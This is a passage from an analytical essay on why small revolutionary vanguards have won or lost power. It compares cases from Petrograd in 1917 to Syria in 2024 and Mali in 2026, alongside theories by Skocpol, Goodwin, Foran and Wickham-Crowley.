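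Even then, some units were ready to fight. A squadron commander told SIGAR that he had reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots to defend the city. After the president left, anyone who could fly an aircraft fled abroad.

Ghani had also spent years trying to weaken the regional leaders most likely to help him, such as Atta Mohammad Noor and Abdul Rashid Dostum, whose northern provinces had a long record of resisting the Taliban. When the Taliban attacked the north early in the offensive, the army had sent reinforcements to the south, and local militias complained that Kabul gave them no support. Noor and others accused Ghani of letting the north fall on purpose. These accusations come from Ghani's rivals, but the feud is well documented.

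### Did the Afghan army refuse to fight?

Biden explained the collapse by saying that Afghan forces had everything they needed except the will to fight. Schroden disputes both parts, arguing that the army could not maintain its own equipment and that many units fought hard. Unofficial reports from early June 2021 put Afghan casualties, soldiers and civilians together, at up to 100 a day. Clark likewise warns against letting the surrenders obscure the violence. Half of the civilian casualties the United Nations recorded in the first six months of 2021 came in May and June.

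SIGAR's emphasis on the American withdrawal has its own weaknesses. Many of the people SIGAR interviewed were former Afghan officials with a motive to blame Washington. The US State and Defense Departments declined to give SIGAR access to their staff, and the Defense Department disputed some of its conclusions.

Najibullah's survival is the best test of SIGAR's explanation. Soviet troops left in 1989, but he stayed in power until the money stopped. Ghani's government fell in 2021 before the last American soldier had left, while it was still receiving large sums. A patron's withdrawal alone therefore does not explain such a fast collapse. Clark attributes part of the difference to how each patron left. The Soviets had spent their last years building up Najibullah's government, whereas the Americans shut Ghani out of their talks with the Taliban and pressed him to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners.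 Thomas Barfield, a scholar of Afghanistan whom SIGAR interviewed, gives more credit to Najibullah's leadership.

I would add the army's design to both explanations. The army could not fight without foreign technicians and aircraft, so money alone could not keep it going.

### Syria, 2024: eleven days after thirteen years

By November 2024, Syria's civil war had lasted thirteen years, and the front lines had barely moved since 2020. On 27 November, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group based in the north-western province of Idlib, launched an offensive. President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December, and the rebels took Damascus the same day.

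HTS grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, which a handful of men from Iraq set up in 2011. By 2024 it had broken with al-Qaeda, had governed much of Idlib for years and probably had between 10,000 and 30,000 fighters.

Assad's army was much larger on paper but in poor condition. Hamrakura's *What Led to the Fall of Syria's Assad?* (2024), a news agency report, says that casualties, defections and draft evasion had roughly halved the army from its pre-war strength of 300,000. Its soldiers were short of supplies and badly paid. Assad offered them a 50% pay rise during the offensive but made no public appearance to rally them, according to The National's *How did the Syrian army collapse so rapidly?* (2024).

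Assad's patrons were almost absent during the final offensive. Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran backs, had sent fighters earlier in the war, and Russia had sent its air force in 2015. By the time of the offensive, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Hezbollah had just suffered heavy losses in a war with Israel. Assad's soldiers found out during the battle that little help was coming, whereas in Afghanistan the patron had announced its departure in advance.

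The rebels also made it easy to stop fighting. They promised safety to soldiers who defected, and in Salamiyah, a town with a large Ismaili Muslim minority, they negotiated their entry with community leaders. Many soldiers elsewhere took off their uniforms and went home.

Researchers agree on most of these causes but weigh them differently. Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri (2025) argue that foreign supporters had done the most to keep Assad in power. They attribute his fall to the erosion of the army, a loss of support even among minorities, and a shift in the regional and international balance. *How Syria's Dynasty Collapsed* (2025) gives more space to domestic decline, especially the grievances of the Sunni majority and the corruption that hollowed out the state. *The fall of the Asad Dynasty in Syria* adds that HTS's relations with its own outside sponsors sped up Assad's fall.

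Belhadj Klaz argues in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* that the rebels did not really topple the government, because its security system collapsed. This usefully corrects accounts that credit everything to HTS, but it slightly overstates the case. The army had been weak for years without collapsing, and it fell apart only when the rebels attacked.

Assad's generals did not remove him first, either. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) asks why they failed to act when the armed forces of Egypt, Libya, Algeria and Sudan had. Belhadj Klaz blames the intelligence services for the army's disintegration. This may be part of the answer, since officers under constant surveillance would find it hard to organise anything. Syria therefore had no open split among its officers comparable to Uganda's coup, and Assad lost support quietly instead.

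Other armed groups contributed to HTS's victory. The Media Line's *The 12-Day Revolution* (2024) lists Turkish-backed factions, the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces and a southern rebel alliance among those that took part. The Turkish-backed factions and the Kurdish-led forces were also fighting each other, but Assad's army still had to face attacks from several directions at once.

### Which cases fit?

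| | Uganda, 1986 | Afghanistan, 1996 | Afghanistan, 2021 | Syria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core at the start | 26–35 people | A few dozen, by the Taliban's account | About 60,000 before the final offensive | Probably 10,000–30,000 before the final offensive |
| Length of the war | Five years | Two years | Almost 20 years | 13 years |
| Government's army | Split by a coup | Divided among factions since 1992 | Scattered, short of supplies, often unpaid | Half its pre-war size, badly paid |
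| Elite splits | Officers overthrew the president | Open war between factions | President against regional leaders | Fading support, but no coup |
| Government's patron | Britain still helping in 1984 | Soviet money ended in 1992 | Withdrew troops, air support and technicians | Largely stayed out of the last battle |
| Winning side at the end | About 20,000 | Tens of thousands, with many former rivals | About 150,000 with militias | HTS and several other armed groups |

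Uganda fits the pattern best because a tiny core grew during a long war and took the capital by force after the government's officers had split the army. The first Taliban campaign also meets all three conditions for a counterexample, although Pakistan's help makes it more like the Khmer Rouge's victory than Castro's.

The Taliban's 2021 takeover fits this pattern poorly. Their 60,000 core fighters were about 0.15% of some 40 million Afghans, almost the same share as the NRA's in Uganda. But they were not a small force compared with the army they faced, and many had decades of experience. Their victory is therefore weak evidence of what a small group can do, though it is good evidence of how quickly a dependent army can dissolve.

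Syria is harder to classify because the result depends on the starting date. In 2011, HTS's founders were a tiny vanguard, and they took thirteen years to win. By November 2024, HTS had an established army and its own territory, and the government's army was much weaker than its size suggested. The later starting date better explains the eleven-day victory, since the founders of 2011 could not have taken Damascus.

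### Mali: a campaign still under way

The jihadist coalition JNIM, which has links to al-Qaeda, is now putting similar pressure on the government of Mali. It has an estimated several thousand fighters across the region. Mali's military junta, under General Assimi Goïta, relies on Africa Corps, a Russian-controlled force.

On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a northern separatist group, attacked Bamako, the capital of Mali, and towns across the country. Their aim was to overthrow the junta, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026). The attackers killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The authorities then arrested several suspects, including serving soldiers, according to allAfrica's *JNIM's Blockade Tactics Threaten West Africa's Trade Corridors* (2026). Five days after the attacks began, JNIM blockaded the capital's western routes, which made it difficult to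 supply food and water.

JNIM has also tried to look more like a government. Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026) reports that JNIM fighters in one village collect taxes and distribute food, medicine and animals to the poor, five years after threatening to cut the throats of anyone who questioned their version of Islam. allAfrica's *Le blocus jihadiste levé sur la route menant à Mourdiah et Nara* (2026) reports that in June the group lifted an almost two-year blockade of a road from Bamako to the towns of Mourdiah and Nara.

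JNIM's treatment of prisoners may work against it, because Malian soldiers who expect to die if they surrender have a strong reason to keep fighting. In July, JNIM and its separatist allies tortured and executed at least 19 soldiers they had captured from a convoy, according to Human Rights Watch. By contrast, Castro's guerrillas released prisoners, and the Taliban offered garrisons safe passage.

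JNIM kept up the pressure into the autumn. In September it attacked a post on the edge of Bamako and used drones against a military drone base at Sévaré, in central Mali, according to allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026). At the end of November it began to blockade Tonka, a town in the northern Timbuktu region, after the army and Africa Corps had stationed troops there. allAfrica's *Les jihadistes du Jnim amorcent le blocus de Tonka, près de Tombouctou* reports that the troops' position came under fire, and the army said it had responded with air strikes. The junta therefore still had its patron fighting beside it and an army that carried out orders far from the capital.

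## Where did similar groups try and fail?

Nearly all the groups described so far won, so it is hard to tell which of their circumstances mattered. Batista's Cuba had corrupt officers, poor peasants and a determined rebel leader, but so did countries where guerrillas lost. A circumstance helps explain victory only if it was more common among winners than among losers.

Statisticians call choosing cases by their outcome "selecting on the dependent variable". *No Other Way Out* (Goodwin 2001) calls it "dangerously misleading", because a researcher can mistake conditions found in many societies for the much rarer causes of revolution. One of its examples is Cold War Honduras, where people were at least as badly off as their neighbours in Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala, but no strong revolutionary movement emerged. Anyone who studied only the neighbours could easily conclude that poverty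 had caused their rebellions.

Some failed groups attacked governments that still controlled their armies. Others attacked when the state was weak and lost anyway, and their defeats are the better test of how much state weakness explains success.

### Tallinn, 1924: an attack on a loyal army

Estonia had fought off Soviet Russia and made peace with it in 1920. Its Communist Party was illegal but worked through legal front organisations, which won 9.5% of the vote in the 1923 parliamentary election and 33% in that year's council election in Tallinn, the capital. By early 1924 many firms were going bankrupt and unemployment was rising fast. The party's leaders thought Estonia was in a "revolutionary situation", without which, according to communist doctrine, a rising could not succeed.

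Hiio's *The Communist coup attempt in Estonia on 1 December 1924* describes a plan for 400 men to seize the government building, the main railway station, the post office and several barracks before dawn. A new government would then ask the Soviet Union for troops. The planners expected resistance from 760 to 830 soldiers, cadets and police, and from about 500 armed volunteers. They hoped the rest of the garrison would stay passive and some units would join them.

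Only 227 men turned up, and more than half of them had no military experience. They had 100 pistols, 60 rifles and carbines, and three submachine guns, and were counting on capturing more weapons. They attacked at 5:30 a.m.

| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Military school | Attackers got into the barracks, but one cadet's resistance gave the others time to fetch their rifles |
| Police cavalry barracks | The attackers' bomb did not explode, and the police opened fire |
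| Ministry of War | Guards drove the attackers out |
| Prison | The squad never received its weapons and went home |
| Tank battalion | A communist soldier sabotaged most of the tanks, but died trying to drive one away |
| Air force squadron | Attackers captured the base |
| Main railway station and post office | Attackers captured both, but government forces retook them within hours |

The rebels captured only one military unit, the air base. When government troops approached, the rebels returned the weapons of the soldiers there and told them to defend the base, but the soldiers killed the rebel commander instead.

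The rising was over by mid-morning. Twenty-one people on the government's side, four of them civilians, and 12 attackers had died. By the end of the month the authorities had executed 97 people whom military courts in the city had sentenced to death.

Estonia's economy and politics were unstable. The country had seven governments between 1920 and 1924, and a minority coalition was in office at the time of the rising in December 1924. But its soldiers still obeyed orders, and most of their officers had fought in the war of independence less than five years earlier. The army had called up some communist sympathisers for training in 1924 but released them before the rising. Petrograd's garrison, by contrast, had stopped obeying the government before the Bolsheviks seized power.

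The Soviet Union backed Estonia's rebels with money, weapons and trained men, but on 10 November the commission overseeing the plan in Moscow warned against striking before preparations were complete. An order to stop went out on 29 November, too late to prevent the attack.

The Communist International, the Moscow-based organisation of communist parties, blamed the failure of the Tallinn uprising on the rebels' isolation. Its manual on uprisings, *Armed Insurrection* (Neuberg, 1928), argues that the Estonian party acted alone, hoping that a successful first blow would bring the workers out. General Unschlicht, whose team wrote the manual's study of Tallinn, had a motive to blame the Estonians because, according to Hiio, he had sat on the commission that oversaw the preparations.

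The manual makes a similar criticism of the German Communist Party, which called a general strike in March 1921, intending to turn it into an uprising. Workers in central Germany went on strike, and some took up arms. The rest of the country did not support them, and the government's much larger forces crushed them.

Neuberg also gives an older example that comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it involves nearly the same population before and after a military defeat. On 14 August 1870, followers of the French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui tried to start an insurrection in Paris, but the public did not support them and they failed. Three weeks later, after the Prussians had defeated the French army at Sedan, the whole city rose.

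### Finland, 1918: taking the capital and losing the war

Finland's revolutionaries also attacked a government that had almost no army. Finland had been a largely self-governing part of the Russian Empire until it declared independence in December 1917. It had no conscript army, and its old police force had disappeared after the February Revolution. Two rival militias had taken their place. The Red Guards were mainly industrial workers allied with the Social Democratic party, and the Civil Guards were mostly middle-class supporters of the conservative government.

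On 25 January 1918 Finland's government declared the Civil Guards its official troops. Three days later the Red Guards, inspired by the Bolsheviks' success, took over Helsinki's government offices, telephone and telegraph services, railway stations and banks. Their leaders formed a revolutionary government, and Russian soldiers still stationed in the country gave them weapons and occasional help in battle.

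The parliament escaped to Vaasa, farther north, and put General Carl Gustaf Mannerheim in command of its forces, known as the Whites. At first he had few men and little ammunition. He introduced conscription, and about a thousand Finnish volunteers whom Germany had trained during the First World War came home to fight for him. At the peak of the civil war, each side had roughly 70,000 to 80,000 troops.

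The Russian troops began to leave in March, and the Whites took the initiative. The Reds lost the decisive battle for Tampere, the country's main industrial city. German troops landed in early April to help the Whites, who controlled the whole country by early May. Hiio reports up to 8,700 deaths in the fighting and more than 8,000 executions, most of them by the Whites. Another 11,652 Reds died in prison camps after the war, mainly from hunger and disease.

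*Why Did the Communists Win or Lose?* (Osinsky and Eloranta, 2014) compares Finland with Russia, Spain and China, and argues that the Finnish Reds lost partly because the state had not completely broken down. Finland had not been a battlefield in the world war, and its parliament, courts and local administration were still working. The government had lost its capital, but it could still raise an army elsewhere.

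They also argue that the Reds lost because they could not win over enough of the countryside. Farm owners provided much of the White army. They made up about 35% of rural households, and many had grown richer before the war. Tenant farmers were divided between those who hoped the revolution would give them land and those who expected to get it through legislation. Landless labourers made up almost half of rural households, but their wages had been rising. Of the more than 3,500 Reds killed at the front, 63% were industrial workers and only 16% were farmworkers.

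This explains why the Reds' army was no larger than the Whites', but not why it lost to one of about the same size. Poor training, weak discipline and the lack of a central command better explain the defeat. German help probably also shortened the war, although the Whites had gained the upper hand before the main German force landed.

Finland is therefore good evidence that a group can seize the capital of a weak state and still lose. It tells us less about small vanguards, because the Red forces grew to more than 2% of the population, a larger share than the army that conquered Cambodia for the Khmer Rouge. The Bolsheviks could take over much of an existing garrison when they seized power. Finland had no national army to win over, so both sides had to build one, and the Whites did it better.

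Osinsky and Eloranta conclude that the collapse of state authority was "necessary, but not sufficient" for the revolutionaries' success in Russia. Finland fits the claim that collapse was not sufficient well. Its necessity is harder to establish from four countries, and Osinsky and Eloranta do not extend their theory to revolutions after the Second World War, such as Cuba's.

### Berlin, January 1919: crowds without soldiers

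In November 1918, Germany lost the First World War and its emperor abdicated. A provisional government led by the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert was trying to hold elections, while radicals demanded a socialist state based on workers' councils.

The crisis began when the government dismissed Berlin's police chief, who sympathised with the radicals. History Today's *The Spartacist Uprising in Berlin* describes him supplying weapons to protesters, who put up barricades. By the evening of 5 January, armed rebels had occupied the offices of the Social Democrats' newspaper and the capital's other leading papers. A revolutionary committee then declared the government deposed, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Newsreel Report on the January Uprising in Berlin 1919*. The committee's leaders included Karl Liebknecht of the Spartacists, a radical socialist group that had just helped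 found the German Communist Party.

Thousands of people answered the call for a general strike and came into the city centre, but the committee could not agree on what to do. Some members wanted to keep fighting, while others opened talks with Ebert. The rebels also failed to persuade army regiments in Berlin to join them.

When the talks broke down, Gustav Noske, who was in charge of defence, sent in the army and the Freikorps, volunteer units of mostly former soldiers. By 11 January Liebknecht and his fellow Spartacist leader Rosa Luxemburg had lost control of events, and the government's forces put down the rising.

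The Communist International blamed the defeat in Tallinn on a lack of crowds. The German rebels in Berlin had crowds but still lost because they had no regiments. The same thing had happened to the Bolsheviks' supporters in July 1917.

Neuberg blames the missed opportunity in Germany on the lack of a party willing to take responsibility for forming a revolutionary government. The committee's indecision supports this, but Ebert also had advantages that Kerensky had lacked. The war was over, so Berlin's soldiers did not have to overthrow him to avoid being sent to the front. He could call on volunteers who were eager to fight the radicals, and many workers supported him.

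*Turbulent Days in Berlin* (German History in Documents and Images) reproduces a newsreel claiming that hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated for the government on 6 January. The company that made the newsreel began by producing war propaganda and leaned conservative, so the number may be exaggerated. Even a much smaller crowd would show that the rebels did not speak for all of Berlin's workers.

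Historians disagree about how much of the rising the Spartacists planned, and some object to naming it after them, so it is a poor test of what a disciplined vanguard could have done in Germany that winter. The rising still shows that a weak government can survive if it finds a few reliable units before its opponents do.

### The foco theory

The Communist International's lesson from October 1917, set out in the communist manual, was that revolutionaries should wait until the ruling classes were in disarray and the masses were ready to act. Guevara, however, concluded from Cuba that a few armed people could help bring about those conditions.

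Che Guevara drew three lessons from the Cuban war, which Kamrava quotes. One was that popular forces could defeat a regular army, and another was that the countryside was the main place to fight in underdeveloped Latin America. The central lesson was that the *foco*, the small nucleus of fighters that gave the theory its name, could create the "subjective" conditions for revolution where "objective" ones, such as poverty or landlessness, already existed. The subjective conditions were people's willingness to revolt and their belief that they could win.

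The guerrillas would settle in a remote area, survive, and win small battles. Each victory would show local peasants that the army could be beaten, and some would join or help. The larger force could then win bigger battles and attract more recruits.

The French philosopher Régis Debray developed the theory in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967). He argued that the guerrilla force should lead the revolution politically instead of taking orders from a party in the city. This reversed the Bolshevik arrangement, in which the party came first and directed the armed men.

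The theory rested on a selective reading of the Cuban war and played down the urban underground that had kept the guerrillas supplied. Kamrava also notes that the peasants of the Sierra Maestra were unusual because they were among the poorest in Cuba and were often squatters with no secure claim to their land. A group that copied the mountain war without urban support, or among peasants who felt more secure, therefore lacked something that had helped the Cuban guerrillas succeed.

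### Bolivia, 1966–1967

Guevara tested the theory himself. After holding senior posts in the Cuban government and taking part in a failed campaign in the Congo, he arrived in Bolivia in November 1966 with a small group of Cuban veterans.

Che Guevara needed Bolivians to join his guerrilla force, but his first local recruits numbered four, then six. He wrote in his diary that recruiting Bolivians was the slowest part of the plan. There were also tensions between the Cubans and the Bolivians who did join.

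In Bolivia, Che Guevara could not count on much help from the cities. On December 31, 1966, he met Mario Monje, the head of the Bolivian Communist Party, who wanted to lead the struggle himself. Guevara refused to give up command, and the party withheld its support.

By April 1967 the guerrillas were cut off, and illness had forced them to divide their forces. "There has not been a single new recruit," Guevara wrote. He no longer expected the peasants to help soon, but hoped that fear would keep most of them neutral until they could be won over. In May the men were living on lard and lard soup, and many had swollen limbs.

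At the end of July 1967, Che Guevara had no more than 22 fighters left in Bolivia. In August he admitted he was beginning to lose control and told his men that anyone who could not go on should say so. The Bolivian army captured him in October and killed him on the 9th.

Castro's force had once been just as small, but his movement's underground sent him new men, while Guevara could not replace the men he lost. The two campaigns are strong evidence against the idea that a small, determined group is enough, although two cases are too few to tell how much each missing source of support mattered.

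The Bolivian army remained intact. It recruited informers among the peasants and attacked areas it suspected of helping the guerrillas. Kamrava thinks these tactics did much to keep Guevara's numbers down. Such brutality has often helped rebels recruit elsewhere, including in Cuba and Uganda, so its effect seems to depend on whether the rebels are strong enough to protect civilians.

Bolivia's recent history also hurt his chances. Goodwin lists its 1952 revolution among the major social revolutions of the past two centuries. The land reform that followed had given many peasants their own plots, so a promise of land was worth less to them than to the squatters of the Sierra Maestra. Finland's farm owners also had something to lose from revolution, and Estonia had broken up its large estates in 1919, five years before the Tallinn rising.

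### How many guerrilla movements won after Cuba?

Very few Latin American guerrilla movements took power after 1959. Goodwin lists only two later social revolutions in the region, in Nicaragua and Grenada, both in 1979. He defines a social revolution as one that quickly transforms society as well as overthrowing the government, so his list does not cover every kind of armed takeover.

The Sandinistas in Nicaragua are the closest parallel to Castro. In Grenada, by contrast, a small group seized power on a tiny island and the population immediately welcomed the change, according to *Taking Power* (Foran 2005).

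Failures are harder to count than victories because small bands could disappear before they attracted much attention. Foran identifies five attempted revolutions in Latin America since 1975 that failed, in Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Peru and the Mexican state of Chiapas. Guevara's Bolivian campaign brings the total to six failures, compared with two victories.

That 25% success rate is almost certainly too high for Cuba's imitators, though it is close to the 26% Chenoweth found for armed campaigns worldwide. Foran's list starts in 1975 and concentrates on movements large enough to compare with successful revolutions, so it misses most of the bands, such as those in Venezuela, that took up arms in the 1960s, when Cuba's example was fresh. It also includes movements that did not copy Castro's, such as Peru's Shining Path, which took its main ideas from Mao Zedong.

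### Did Cuba's success make it harder to copy?

Castro's imitators may have failed partly because his victory in 1959 had alerted governments to the threat. In 1956, Batista's officers and American officials had little reason to think that 20 men in the mountains could bring down a government. The US Army published a study of Castro's victory in 1963, and American special forces later trained the Bolivian battalion that captured Guevara.

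Castro's victory also gave wealthy people and army officers elsewhere more reason to stick with an unpopular government. He had made moderate promises in 1958 and then turned Cuba into a communist state, so a later guerrilla leader who made the same promises would have found it harder to reassure them.

Both points make later failures weaker evidence about Castro's chances. If his success changed how governments responded, his odds in 1956 could have been better than the later record suggests.

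Better-prepared enemies may not fully explain why Cuba's imitators failed. Cuba's success also gave imitators experienced fighters and a government willing to support them. The Sandinistas won twenty years later despite American opposition, and Goodwin describes Washington's campaign against Central American revolutionaries as brutal and largely ineffectual. In Bolivia, Guevara was already struggling to recruit before the American-trained battalion went after him, so his enemies' better preparation was at most part of the reason he lost.

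European governments had also learned from the Bolsheviks. Hiio reports that the heads of the Finnish, Estonian and Latvian security police met in Helsinki in November 1925 to exchange information about communist activity. Estonia had by then revived its volunteer defence force, and the communist underground there did not recover until 1928. A group planning to repeat a famous victory can therefore learn more from the record of its imitators than from the victory itself, because the group's opponents will have studied that victory too.

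## Which conditions separated the winners from the losers?

In all seven victories described so far, the government's army had already collapsed or did so under attack, and the rebels had support well beyond their own members. Three of the losing groups had much the same advantages but lost because the government found other troops. The army's collapse therefore seems to have mattered most when no other troops could replace it.

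### Twelve cases, six conditions

The table compares those seven victories with five defeats. "Yes" means the condition clearly held before the final push for power. "Partly" means it came late, was limited, or held in only part of the country. "No" means it was absent or too slight to matter much.

Every long armed campaign is a war, so the war column includes only other wars that were still going on or had ended less than five years earlier. The coalition column excludes soldiers who refused to fight, because the army column already covers them.

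| Case | Result | War | Elite fracture | Army disintegration | Loss of a patron | Outside help for rebels | Coalition much wider than core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, October 1917 | Won | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cuba, 1959 | Won | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cambodia, 1975 | Won | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 1986 | Won | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
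| Afghanistan, 1996 | Won | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Won | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Syria, 2024 | Won | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Petrograd, July 1917 | Lost | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Finland, 1918 | Lost | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Berlin, 1919 | Lost | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
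| Tallinn, 1924 | Lost | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bolivia, 1967 | Lost | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Historians could reasonably dispute several of these ratings. Uganda is rated "partly" for war because the invasion that removed Idi Amin ended two years before Museveni took up arms and seven years before he won. In Cambodia, the United States stopped bombing and refused extra aid but kept flying in supplies until the last week. Finland is rated "yes" for disintegration because it had no national army.

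### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if nobody wins without it, and sufficient if everyone who has it wins, so one counterexample is enough to disprove either claim.

All seven winners benefited at least partly from the army's disintegration, so it may be a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, since Finland's Reds rose against a government with no army and still lost.

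All seven winners also had a wide coalition, at least in part, but so did the losers in Finland and Berlin, so it does not separate the two groups. Elite fracture narrowly fails as a necessary condition because Syria's elite did not split openly. War, the loss of a patron and outside help are more clearly unnecessary, since each was absent in at least two winning cases.

Seven victories are too few to prove that any condition is necessary. If a third of all such victories happened without the army falling apart, a random sample of seven would still include none of them about 6% of the time, because (2/3)⁷ is about 0.06. These seven are also well-known cases, not a random sample. If "partly" counts as "no", none of the six conditions was present in every victory.

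The table also cannot show whether the broken army or the wide coalition mattered more, because in all twelve cases either both conditions were present, at least partly, or neither was.

### War

Cuba is the clearest evidence that rebels do not need a foreign war to win. The only war Batista's army was fighting was the one Castro had started. Afghanistan in 2021 is similar because the government's army was worn down by the Taliban's own war.

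A recent war did not guarantee a vanguard's success either. The rising in Berlin failed just after Germany had lost a world war. Estonia had won its war of independence, which left it with experienced officers ready to defend the new state. The outcome of a war may therefore matter more than whether one took place.

Osinsky and Eloranta argue that only the mass mobilisation wars of the first half of the twentieth century could break a state so completely that communists had a chance of taking power. In such a war, the government drafts millions of poor men, arms them and trains them to act together. Russia drafted about 15 million in the First World War. If losses mount with no end in sight, these soldiers may turn against the government.

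China is the best evidence for this argument, because the same party was weak before a war and strong after it. In the mid-1930s the Chinese Communists were at a low point, and the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek was preparing a final campaign against them. Japan's full-scale invasion in 1937 forced him to ally with them instead. By 1945 the Communist army had grown from 40,000 to more than a million.

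Osinsky and Eloranta's other main contrast is Spain, where no major foreign war had weakened the army before the civil war of 1936–1939. The left-wing Republic began with control of about 60% of the population and slightly more troops than General Francisco Franco, but Franco had most of the benefits of a working professional army. Spain is an awkward comparison for vanguards because Franco was rebelling against an elected government.

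They excluded later revolutions because the rise of the Soviet Union and communist China had changed the world balance of power. This limit is sensible, but it leaves out six of the seven victories in the table. Across all seven, war looks like one of several ways to break an army. In Cuba, two years of guerrilla fighting and a corrupt officer corps broke it.

### Elite fracture

Open splits among officers, politicians or wealthy groups preceded six of the seven victories. It is hard to tell how much these splits contributed to the victories, because the rebels' success partly caused several of them. Ugandan officers overthrew Obote after heavy losses against Museveni's guerrillas, and Cuban officers' plots multiplied after Batista's summer offensive had failed.

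Some governments are more likely to split than others. Foran argues that dictators who keep power to themselves are especially vulnerable because they shut out the middle classes and even the rich, which gives everyone the same enemy. Wealthy people may then join the opposition if they think they can remove the dictator without losing everything else. An army that rules as an institution tends to keep more support among the elite.

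Goodwin adds that under a highly personal dictatorship the ruler and the state can become so entangled that they fall together. Cuba fits this well, since Batista had promoted officers for loyalty to him, and his army stopped resisting within days of his departure.

Goodwin's main argument is that strong revolutionary movements form in response to political oppression and indiscriminate violence, not only to poverty. People may see "no other way out" when they cannot vote out the government and its soldiers attack them whether or not they rebel. If the state is also too weak to enforce its laws throughout its territory, it will struggle to destroy the resulting movement.

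Batista and Obote fit this argument. Batista refused to hold early elections, and Obote's soldiers treated the villagers of Luwero as enemies. But Kerensky's government in 1917 was far more open than the monarchy it had replaced. It included moderate socialists, had promised elections and had released Bolsheviks from prison. It still fell, because soldiers would not obey it.

Goodwin studied the Cold War, so the Russian case does not refute him, but it suggests that repression better explains why people take up arms than whether they win. He similarly distinguishes the states most likely to produce revolutionary movements from those most likely to fall to them.

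### Army disintegration

The sociologist Theda Skocpol set out the best-known theory of revolution as state breakdown in *France, Russia, China*. She argues that in all three revolutions, the central administration and army stopped working, peasants rebelled widely, and political movements from the margins of the elite took advantage.

Skocpol argues that the breakdown came mainly from outside. More modern states put military and economic pressure on monarchies that depended on landowners, who often blocked the taxes and reforms needed to keep up. She quotes the historian Christopher Lasch's line that "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". She concludes that organised revolutionaries could have a great effect only after the administration and army had broken down.

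Skocpol tests this by comparing her three revolutions with similar countries that avoided revolution and with failed attempts, such as Russia in 1905 and Prussia in 1848. This makes her argument stronger than one based only on successes.

October 1917 fits her theory very well, since the garrison had stopped obeying the government months before the Bolsheviks could command it. The Taliban's first victory also fits, because Afghanistan's national army had broken up before the movement existed.

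The order of events was different in Cuba, Cambodia, Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria. In all four, the army was in poor condition but still held much of its ground when the final offensive began. The rebels or their allies had helped wear it down, so organised groups had a large effect before the breakdown.

Goodwin recognises that rebels sometimes create their own opportunities. Foran gives the example of Cuba, where Castro's movement helped cause an economic downturn in 1958 by disrupting the sugar harvest. He also criticises Skocpol's approach more generally, pointing out that structures do not change by themselves, so they cannot fully explain why change happens.

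Skocpol was explaining the fall of old agrarian monarchies, so these later cases limit her theory without disproving it. All seven victories fit a weaker version of her claim, that no vanguard takes the capital from an army that stays intact to the end.

### How to compare combinations of conditions

Several of these conditions may matter only in combination. Researchers can look for such combinations with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for comparing a modest number of cases. As *QCA for Field Research* (2025) explains, the researcher first describes each case as a set of conditions and an outcome, then builds a "truth table" that groups cases of the same type.

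In the simplest version, a condition is either present (1) or absent (0). If two groups of cases have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, the researcher can drop that condition, leaving a shorter description that covers both groups.

The sociologist Timothy Wickham-Crowley used this approach in his 1992 book *Guerrillas and Revolution in Latin America*, which covers the years 1956 to 1990. Chamberlain (2007), in *Wickham-Crowley, Timothy P. 1992*, summarises the results. Revolutionaries took power only where four conditions came together:

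- Peasants strongly supported the guerrillas.
- The guerrillas had substantial military strength.
- The ruler was a dictator who ran the state through personal favours and the army.
- The United States withdrew its support from him.

Wickham-Crowley also explains how these conditions are connected. A personal dictator pushes the guerrillas to look for allies in every class, and he has too little support of his own to resist such an alliance. The alliance promises elections and a constitution, which makes it harder for Washington to keep backing him. Castro's moderate promises in 1958 fit this account. A dictator may therefore lose his patron partly because the coalition against him is wide.

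Some guerrillas had strong peasant support but faced an elected government or collective military rule, and they lost or at best fought to a stalemate, even where the United States had withdrawn its support from the government. Neither a wide coalition nor the government's loss of its patron was therefore enough for victory. In another group of failures, which includes the Bolivian campaign, the guerrillas had neither peasant support nor much military strength, and they usually faced a stronger government with American backing.

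Personal dictators, though vulnerable, also survived when no strong guerrilla movement opposed them, as in Haiti, Paraguay and Panama. Nicaragua allows a closer comparison because the Somoza family ruled it throughout. The regime withstood weak guerrillas between 1958 and 1963, then fell to much stronger ones in 1979.

### Foran's five factors

Foran applied the method to revolutions across the Third World. He gives each of his five factors a letter:

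- **A:** the economy grows but depends on richer countries, and many people are left worse off.
- **B:** the state is repressive and excludes most groups, usually under one ruler. (A colonial government or a fully open democracy can also be vulnerable.)
- **C:** shared ideas and traditions of resistance bring different groups together.
- **D:** the economy turns down.
- **E:** outside control loosens, for example because a powerful state is distracted by war or divided over whether to help.

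Foran codes his five main successes (Mexico, China, Cuba, Iran and Nicaragua) as ABCDE. A capital letter means that a factor is present, and a lowercase letter means that it is absent.

He also studied eight failed attempts, including those in El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru. Many factors were only partly present in these cases, so he analysed them twice. When he counted partial factors as present, six attempts came out as ABCDe and two as AbCDe. These patterns differ only in B, so they reduce to ACDe. When he counted partial factors as absent, four came out as AbcDe and four as Abcde, which reduce to Abce.

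Foran uses the generous coding to explain why people attempted a revolution and the strict coding to explain why they failed. He is open about this, but it makes his theory hard to disprove. A half-formed culture of resistance, for example, can help explain both the attempt and its failure.

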